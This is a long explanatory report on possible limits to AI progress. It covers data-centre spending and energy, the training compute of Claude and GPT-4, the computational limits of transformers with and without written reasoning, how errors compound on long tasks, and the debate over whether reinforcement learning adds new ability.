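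Companies are still building quickly. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on data centres in 2025, and Google's parent, Alphabet, raised its spending plans to $85 billion. In April 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for several gigawatts of computing capacity from 2027, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic raportează pentru prima dată venituri mai mari decât rivalul său OpenAI*. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Mediafax also reports growing American opposition to new data centres, which could delay construction even where money and chips are available.

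A comment on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* estimates that the largest training systems of 2026 use about a gigawatt and that their raw computing power grows 12-fold every two years. Better chips can provide some of that growth without using more electricity. But even if power use only doubled each year, a one-gigawatt system would need 512 gigawatts after nine years, about as much as the United States uses on average. Growth must therefore slow within a decade or so unless efficiency improves enormously, though computing power could be hundreds of times today's level by then.

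Money could run out sooner. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) puts the total for four of OpenAI's computing contracts at about $710 billion, payable over several years. Spread over seven years, that would be about $100 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Infobae cites. It had hardly grown since September and was almost 20% below the company's target for the quarter. OpenAI didn't confirm these figures but said its business revenue had doubled in the third quarter. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, fell 12% after the report.

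Only two weeks earlier, on 19 November, investors had put a record $81.3 billion into Anthropic's stock market listing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Developers can also hold back by choice. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January at the earliest so that it can strengthen its safeguards first. A gap in the record of new models in 2027 could therefore have a financial or political cause unrelated to the limits of transformers.

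### How much computation the leading models took

Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a count that includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, as backslashN notes. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, explained the disclosure on 4 December 2026. He said that outsiders generally overestimate the computation its models need, and that much of the recent gain in ability has come from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

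OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to the leaked figures in Transformer's article. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed of roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Most Claude models of 2026 thus used at most five times as much computation as GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, and many used less than that. Better methods may have contributed far more over the same period. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls about sixfold each year, which would compound to more than 500-fold in three and a half years.

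But the word "most" allows for exceptions, and they may be the strongest models. Nesov points out that the statement allows a higher figure for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, and supposes about 3 × 10²⁶ for the first version of Fable 5. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos took around 10²⁷. Both are outsiders' estimates, and Nesov has already lowered his figures for other Claude models after the disclosure. Some models that advanced the frontier used less than 10²⁶, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the best one did.

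The computation counted for one training run also leaves out computation that contributed to the model indirectly. If a large model writes training text for a smaller one, the smaller one benefits from computation that isn't in its own total. This may be common. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a report by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Opus successfully in 2024 but kept it internal, and used it to write data for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's answers. The total also omits experiments, which take a lot of computation because researchers have to try many methods to find the few that reduce how much the final run needs.

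Drawing on Anthropic's experience, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research, 机器之心 reports. On the same basis, he calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

Capping the size of single training runs would therefore limit ability only weakly, but capping a company's total computation might limit it strongly, depending on whether researchers could keep finding better methods with the chips they already have. McCandlish expects AI systems to take over more of that research and speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow. The evidence so far can't confirm this, because computing power and methods have improved together every year. A much better test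 would be whether a company's models kept improving at the old rate while its stock of chips stayed the same size for two years, but the leading companies have all been buying more.

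## What a transformer can and cannot compute

A larger training budget allows a deeper network, but every trained transformer does a fixed number of steps in sequence to produce each token. Some problems need more steps as they grow, so a single pass very probably can't solve them at every size. This limit applies only to a model that answers at once. A transformer that writes out its reasoning can in principle do any calculation that an ordinary computer can finish in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. In practice, though, training may not find the right procedure, and long reasoning leaves many opportunities for mistakes.

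### The depth of a single pass

A transformer works through its layers in order, and each layer processes all positions in the text at once. In a model with 100 layers, the longest chain of dependent operations is about 100 layers long, whether the text has 1,000 tokens or 100,000. The extra tokens only add work that is done in parallel.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) formalizes this observation by proving that a single pass through a transformer can only solve problems in TC⁰. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and a polynomial number of gates. Attention computes weighted averages, and threshold circuits can do the necessary sums and divisions in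 constant depth. Each layer therefore corresponds to a circuit of constant depth, and so does any fixed number of layers.

The theorem assumes that the number of layers stays the same as the text grows, and that the precision of the numbers inside the network is proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. For a million tokens, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, which is close to the 16 or 32 bits that real models use. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that a transformer with a constant number of bits of precision falls into a weaker class and can't even determine whether most of the bits in a long string are 1. Older proofs that transformers can compute anything a computer can assumed infinite precision.

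Drawing conclusions from rules such as "if A and B are true, then C is true" is probably outside TC⁰. Some rules apply only after others have established their conditions, and nobody knows a general way to compress a chain of a thousand such rules into a few parallel rounds. This is uncertain because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of polynomial-time problems, though most researchers believe it is.

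The theorem also concerns exact solutions for inputs of every length, so it may have no effect at practical lengths. Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups and a list of instructions rearranges the cups. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) cites composing such rearrangements as a problem that no fixed number of layers can solve for every length of list, again under a standard conjecture. But a network could combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand instructions would take 10 rounds and a million would take 20, which a 100-layer network might well have room for.

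Cotton-Barratt's division problem is in the class. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024), which studies transformers whose numerical precision is far higher than is practical, cites a construction of constant-depth threshold circuits for division. If a model can't divide long numbers in one pass, the reason must be its size or its training.

### What written reasoning adds

When a model writes a token and reads it back, the next pass can start from the result of the previous one. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning can therefore carry out a chain of dependent operations up to a million layers long. In the cup problem, the model can write down the arrangement after each instruction, so each pass only has to apply one instruction.

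*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that transformers without such intermediate results mostly scored about 20% on a task with five possible answers, no better than guessing. It also proves that a transformer writing T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the amount of reasoning:

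| Reasoning tokens for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups; at most what a computer can solve in roughly n² steps |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

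The proof of the last row shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each token records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the past movements to find the machine's position, then retrieves the symbol the machine wrote when it was last there. The proof uses an idealised form of attention, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 result that transformers with the usual form can also simulate any Turing machine if their reasoning can be as long as needed.

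The number of reasoning tokens can be very large. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a number of steps quadratic in the input length is enough to determine whether a path of one-way links connects two points in a network. If the constant factor is 1, an input of 1,000 tokens takes a million reasoning tokens, and an input of 100,000 takes ten billion.

Experiments support the theory about where written reasoning helps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that it helped only on benchmarks built on inherently sequential problems, and not on tasks in TC⁰. The paper also cites a 2021 experiment on school mathematics problems, in which the accuracy of a 6-billion-parameter model fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it was trained to answer without intermediate steps. Some proposed designs add steps without writing, by running the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between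 Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that these designs can do at least as much as a chain of thought when they run as many repetitions as the chain has steps.

### What training finds

A proof that some setting of the weights solves a problem doesn't show that training will find that setting. Altabaa and colleagues tested how well seven theories predict what transformers learn. They trained small four-layer transformers on 19 tasks of increasing size. A prediction that transformers learn the tasks in TC⁰ would have been right for only 10 of the 19. Across the theories, predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy.

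The clearest failure was parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Parity is in TC⁰, but even with eight-bit strings and 65,536 training examples, the transformers got only 50% to 59% of the training examples right. Altabaa and colleagues suspect the cause is the task's sensitivity, meaning that changing any one bit reverses the answer. Earlier theoretical work showed that weights which solve such a task stop working after a very small change. Training adjusts weights gradually, so it is unlikely to find such weights.

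Whether a transformer learns a task can depend on how it is trained. Small transformers failed to learn to tell whether a graph contains a given connection when they received feedback only on the final answer, but they could learn the task with feedback on every connection.

Without reasoning, none of the five large language models tested could reliably tell which of two symbols was more common in a list of 128, although small transformers trained for this task managed it with lists of 256. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the largest size tested, 128. Its failures included adding binary numbers, which is also in TC⁰. What these models can do evidently depends on their training and on how much they write, and is hard to predict from the circuit class alone.

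### Whether errors must compound

Even a model that has learned the right procedure can make mistakes while carrying it out. In a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", Yann LeCun argued that such mistakes accumulate. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ, so a model with a 1% error rate per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps correctly. An answer of 10,000 tokens, each correct with probability 0.999, would be entirely correct less than once in 20,000 attempts.

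The argument sets no maximum length if the error rate can keep falling. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) also notes that the argument assumes that the error rate is constant, that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them.

Suppose instead that a correct piece of work goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and that the model repairs a faulty one with probability c. If sₙ is the probability that the work is correct after n steps, then

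sₙ = (1 − ε) sₙ₋₁ + c (1 − sₙ₋₁).

In the long run this settles at c/(c + ε), whatever the length of the task. For an error rate of 1% per step:

| Chance of repair per step | Long-run chance that the work is correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.01% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 20% | 95% |

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used the same limit in an argument against transformers. They considered only recovery by luck, as when a wrong intermediate result happens to lead to the right answer. Since that is rare, they concluded that long calculations almost always fail. A model that runs its program, reads the error message and fixes the fault has a much higher c, and the same formula gives the opposite conclusion.

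A model can't repair a mistake that its checks miss, and it may not be able to undo a payment or a deleted file. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps and 5% of those mistakes escape every check, it makes a fatal mistake on 0.05% of steps. The chance of success still falls exponentially, but it takes 1,386 steps to fall to one half, compared with 69 without repair.

Voting can also reduce errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, demonstrated this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks has to move from one peg to another. Only one disk may move at a time, three pegs are available, and no disk may lie on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. The researchers gave every move to a separate call of a language model and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of all others.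 If the right answer has probability p and there is one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the chance of a mistake is about one in a million per move, so a solution of a million moves succeeds about a third of the time. A lead of four votes raises the success rate to 99% and takes about four calls per move. Meyerson and colleagues completed more than a million moves without an error, using fairly small models that didn't produce long reasoning. But they had divided the task into steps beforehand, and many real projects don't come with such a division. Voting also works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step.

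### Experiments with long tasks

*Faith and Fate* is now mainly of historical interest, because Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. In 2023, ChatGPT multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%, and accuracy fell to almost zero for longer numbers. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones, even after training on written-out working. In one test on a size it had not practised, 82% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working, which suggests that it had partly memorised products. The researchers concluded that transformers may have a fundamental weakness in combining steps. They also noted that transformers can in theory express all the tasks in the study, so the experiments show what these models had not learned in training.

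*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) made a similar argument about models trained to reason at length. The researchers chose four puzzles whose size they could vary: the Tower of Hanoi, a game of swapping red and blue checkers, rearranging stacked blocks, and a river crossing in which actors and their agents share a small boat. They ran each puzzle 25 times at each size, allowing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens, and used a simulator to check every move.

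The reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both scored almost zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river crossing that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river crossings are rare in the training text.

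Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, yet the researchers had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen added that long lists of moves may exceed the models' output limit. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials.

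The objection about the river crossing is correct, and Apple's revised paper covers only cases with fewer than six pairs. The output limit explains less of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi, because by Lawsen's own estimate 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 disks, and most models failed before 9. Shojaee and colleagues report that with 8 disks the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255.

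In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of long outputs, but the model still failed from about 8 disks. On solvable river crossings, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but it struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

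Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which partly explains the sudden collapse. With a constant error rate of 0.27% per move, the chance of a perfect solution would be 84% for 6 disks, 50% for 8 and 6% for 10. But the error rate must have risen with the number of disks. If it were constant and the first mistake typically came around move 40, only about 60% of 31-move solutions would succeed, yet Claude solved almost all of them. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) kept the number of disks at 10, put the rule for each move in the prompt, and varied only how many moves the model had to write. The results fitted an accumulation of small random errors and showed no sign of a breakdown in reasoning.

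Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists words with a number for each, and the model has to keep a running total as further words arrive. Most of the open models they tested were almost perfect on the first word. But when the models had to answer directly, even the best one's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns.

The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers planted mistakes in the record of the model's earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and larger models were just as susceptible. The errors are therefore not independent, and long tasks are harder than pⁿ suggests. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

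The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Words added in one turn |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning | at most 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

If its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one mistake per 10,000 steps. The circuit theorem doesn't explain the low figure for DeepSeek-V3, because addition can be done in parallel and lies in TC⁰. Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about current models, which different training might change.

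### A limit on steps, not on the design

These results set a firm limit on how many steps a transformer can carry out in sequence. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can run at most about 100,000 layers one after another, so it cannot solve a problem that needs more, whatever its weights. Developers can raise that limit by adding layers or allowing longer reasoning. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design as parallel as the transformer has a similar limit. That parallelism made training on trillions of tokens affordable, so if they are right, any design that avoids the limit on a single pass would be slower to train.

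In theory, a transformer that generates enough tokens can solve any polynomial-time problem that another design can. The other system runs as a program on a computer, and a transformer can in principle imitate that program one step at a time. This would take an enormous amount of computation, since each elementary step could take a full pass through hundreds of billions of parameters. But a model with access to a computer can write the program and run it instead, as the models in Lawsen's test could have done for the Tower of Hanoi.

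Any ceiling on the transformer design would therefore have to come from what training can teach it. The evidence would be an error rate that stops falling even as model size, training and reasoning length all increase. Experiments so far compare finished models, and the closest to such a test is Sinha and colleagues' comparison of different sizes within two families of open models. The larger models completed more turns, with no sign of levelling off, but neither family had more than four sizes.

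## Whether reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have their own ceiling

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to stop at human ability, because a grader can reward a right answer even if no person could have found it. Researchers have measured ceilings for it, but each applies only to one model, one training method and one set of problems, and changes as small as using more precise arithmetic have raised some of them. Two other limits are harder to overcome. A model learns little from problems it almost never solves, and where nobody can reliably tell good answers from bad ones, training can't improve answers beyond what the judge can recognize as better.

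### Attempt, score, adjust

In the usual method, the training program gives the model a problem and collects a group of attempts, each with its own chain of thought. A grader then gives each attempt a reward r, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The program makes every token in the right attempts a little more probable and every token in the wrong ones a little less probable, then moves on to other problems with the adjusted model.

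If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every A is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, stress that this happens on the problems a model must learn from to extend its abilities. The model also learns nothing from problems it always solves. In *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 report on a reasoning model, Microsoft AI describes how it avoids both cases. Its program makes 16 attempts at a problem. If between 5% and 80% of them succeed, it goes on to 128 attempts, and if not, it drops the problem.

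Microsoft's graders for mathematics compare the final answer with a known one. For software, they run tests from real projects. Some of the tests fail before the repair and must pass after it, and the rest must keep passing.

In pretraining, an answer better than the author's counts as a bad prediction. In reinforcement learning, people still choose the tasks and build the graders, but a grader that runs a program can give the highest reward to any program that works, without comparing it with anything a person wrote.

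### What Go had that most tasks lack

Go shows how far reward alone can take a program. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate recorded human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, skipped the human games. It knew only the rules, began with random moves and learned from the results of games against itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

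Go suits this method unusually well. A computer can simulate the game exactly and play millions of games at little expense, and the rules determine the winner. There are at most a few hundred legal moves on each turn, so even random play produces finished games. A program that plays against itself always has an opponent of equal strength, so it wins about half its games however good it gets and can always learn something from the result.

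A language model that started reinforcement learning from random weights would almost never earn a reward. Microsoft's model chooses among about 200,000 tokens, so random choice would produce a given three-token answer about once in 8 × 10¹⁵ attempts. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, conclude that learning from reward alone is not yet practical for language models, so developers always start from a pretrained one. Researchers disagree about whether the human text used in pretraining also limits how far reinforcement learning can go.

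### New ability or more reliable ability

The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p in each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, because 0.99²⁵⁶ is about 0.08. If it solves the problem in 0.1% of attempts, the chance is 23%. Testing with a high k, the number of attempts per problem, can therefore reveal abilities that a model rarely shows.

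In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given a single attempt. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

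Lucky guesses could produce such a result, so the researchers read the reasoning behind some of the answers. Of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that the base model solved, it had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on 24. They also found that the base models already gave the trained models' solutions a reasonable probability. They concluded that current training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, while the range of problems it can solve stays the same or shrinks.

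A made-up benchmark shows how average performance can rise while this range shrinks. Suppose that training greatly improves the model on half of the problems and makes it worse on the others:

| | Success rate, first half | Success rate, second half | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | nearly 100% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

Almost any user would prefer the model trained with reinforcement learning, but the base model can solve more of the problems if someone checks 256 answers to each.

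### Replies to the pass@k result

A project called ProRL soon reported the opposite. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) says that ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, and that the model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the gains in range came on tasks where the base model did poorly, such as puzzles with shapes made of letters. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both sides are right, because early training narrows a model's range and prolonged training widens it.

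Other replies question the measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are right, which excludes the base models' lucky guesses. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that ordinary training is bound to lower pass@256 even if the model learns something new. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already close to 100% and can barely rise. Further training on that problem only makes the model's most common solutions more likely and its rarer ones less likely, and other problems may need the rarer ones.

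In their experiment, a model trained on the same problems 20 times. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on such problems requires a method that penalises failures directly, because comparing eight failures with one another gives no signal.

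The most direct evidence of new ability comes from tasks that the base model can hardly do. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested an image-reading model on mazes. The base model never found a route of five or more steps, even with 512 attempts. After training, the model managed routes of about six steps, up from two. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both gains and losses in one model with 14 billion parameters. Training on mathematics often lowered its pass@1024 on mathematics benchmarks, but on a planning puzzle that it had rarely solved, pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%.

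Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in the solutions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. These strategies may not be new to the base model, because a strategy it uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time.

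Chess allows a closer look because researchers can estimate the probability a model gives to every legal move. Shen and colleagues trained small models on human games, then used reinforcement learning to train them on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the models already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

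The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so the base model could in principle produce any solution, and what matters is how often it does. Suppose a problem takes four steps and the base model gets each one right 5% of the time. It solves the problem about 6 times in a million, so it would almost certainly fail even with 256 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 50%, the model solves the problem 6% of the time. The base model could already do each step occasionally, but for practical purposes the ability to solve the whole problem is new.

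Experiments on such combinations have had mixed results. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with, and arithmetic expressions with structures they had not seen. *OMEGA* (2025) found large gains on separate mathematical skills but much smaller gains on problems that combined them. In most of its tests that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero.

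Outside help can let a model solve problems that it previously failed on every attempt. Cai and colleagues gave each model 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of its ability, showed it a teacher model's worked solutions to about 20 problems near that edge, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points above the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below. The teacher supplied the missing ideas, so this doesn't show that a model would have found them through reinforcement learning alone. Yue and colleagues had also found that learning from a stronger model can add ability.

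*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a current consensus that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close a task is to what the base model can already do. Reinforcement learning makes the model more reliable on tasks where it already succeeds, and may add new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability. Most of the experiments on this question used models with at most 32 billion parameters and short training runs, so they can't show how far months of training would move that limit in the largest models.

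### A fitted ceiling

Khatri and colleagues came closest to measuring a ceiling. They spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on reinforcement learning, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and a collection of 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and regularly measured the model's average success rate on them. The results followed an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

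where C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ the success rate at the start, and A the level that the curve approaches. M is the amount of computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. With B = 2, close to the value for their best method, the model has made 90% of the gain at three times M and 99% at ten times M. Beyond that, more computing power brings almost nothing.

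In their longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and got a ceiling, A, of 0.645. They then continued to 100,000 hours, and the success rate levelled off close to that value. The longer run was an important test because other curves also fitted the early data. A power law, the kind of formula used for pretraining loss, gave a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 when they left out more of the early points.

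Some changes to the training moved A, while others mainly affected how fast the model approached it:

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different formula for adjusting token probabilities | Much higher ceiling |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| More problems in each training step | Slower start, higher ceiling |
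| A much larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Sending updated weights to the attempting model without waiting for a full batch | Faster, similar ceiling |
| Different ways of averaging and rescaling rewards | Mostly speed |

These effects depend on the rest of the method. When Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from their finished method, most versions ended at about the same level, and even the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model.

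The value 0.645 is a ceiling on how often one small model, trained with one method on one collection of problems, solves similar problems in a single attempt of limited length. The larger model was also a transformer, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the computing power the smaller one used for reinforcement learning, so the ceiling isn't a limit of the transformer design. It also has no particular relation to human ability. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so it had to level off eventually, even if the model could go on to harder problems.

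Most training runs are too short to show whether reinforcement learning has a ceiling. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-curve and a straight line to their results against the logarithm of computing power, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When they almost doubled the computing power, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off.

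Better pretraining appears to raise the level that reinforcement learning reaches. In the chess experiments, models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more text also tended to improve faster. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. For their smallest chess models, the only ones trained long enough for a reliable S-curve, pretraining loss also predicted the fitted ceiling. A ceiling measured on one base model is therefore a poor guide to the ceiling of the next.

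### The cost of further gains

Even without a ceiling, progress could become too expensive. In October 2025 Toby Ord estimated how much computing power further gains would take, using charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, o1's score rose from about 33% to 66% when the computing power used for reinforcement learning increased a hundredfold. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take roughly 10,000 times as much computing power. The combined results for o1 and o3 fit this estimate, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

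The early gains took little extra computing power because companies had started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing power as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that other companies were close to it. He estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much computing power for reinforcement learning, which nobody could afford.

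His other argument, in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), concerns information. Late in pretraining, each token still tells the model about 3 bits that it could not predict. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong grader, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it learns a single bit, and on long tasks a million. Even one bit is the most it can get, when it succeeds half of the time. At a success rate of 1%, the expected information is only

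−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Ord cautions that the figures limit how much information is available to the model, not how well it uses that information, and that graders can give partial credit. He adds that a bit of information about whether a proof works may be worth far more than a bit about the wording of a forum comment. He expects reinforcement learning to produce deep but narrow skills, as with DeepMind's Go program, which was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses.

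Microsoft started from a model that had never seen written-out reasoning, and reports that its scores kept rising over many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. The finished model scored 97% on the 2025 AIME. Each step used at most 12,000 attempts, so 10,000 steps would provide no more than 120 million bits of right-or-wrong feedback, or about 15 megabytes. By comparison, pretraining on 30 trillion tokens at 3 bits each provides roughly 11 terabytes. A tiny amount of feedback can evidently change a great deal in a model that already has the knowledge. This fits Yue and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning mostly draws on what the model already has.

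The shape of Microsoft's curves agrees with Ord's estimate, because scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of computing power. But the curves don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because during the science and mathematics run Microsoft also switched to newer base models and raised the maximum answer length from 8,000 tokens to 128,000.

Ord's estimate did not turn into a slowdown, mainly because his 10,000-fold figure applies to a fixed base model and a fixed method, and developers kept improving both. He expected one more jump after GPT-5 that would take relatively little compute, yet the main capability indexes stayed on their earlier trends through 2026, and OpenAI's models produced their results on open mathematics problems in October 2026. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations in total, so their gains can't have come from increasing compute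 by as much as Ord's curve requires.

### Returns to longer reasoning

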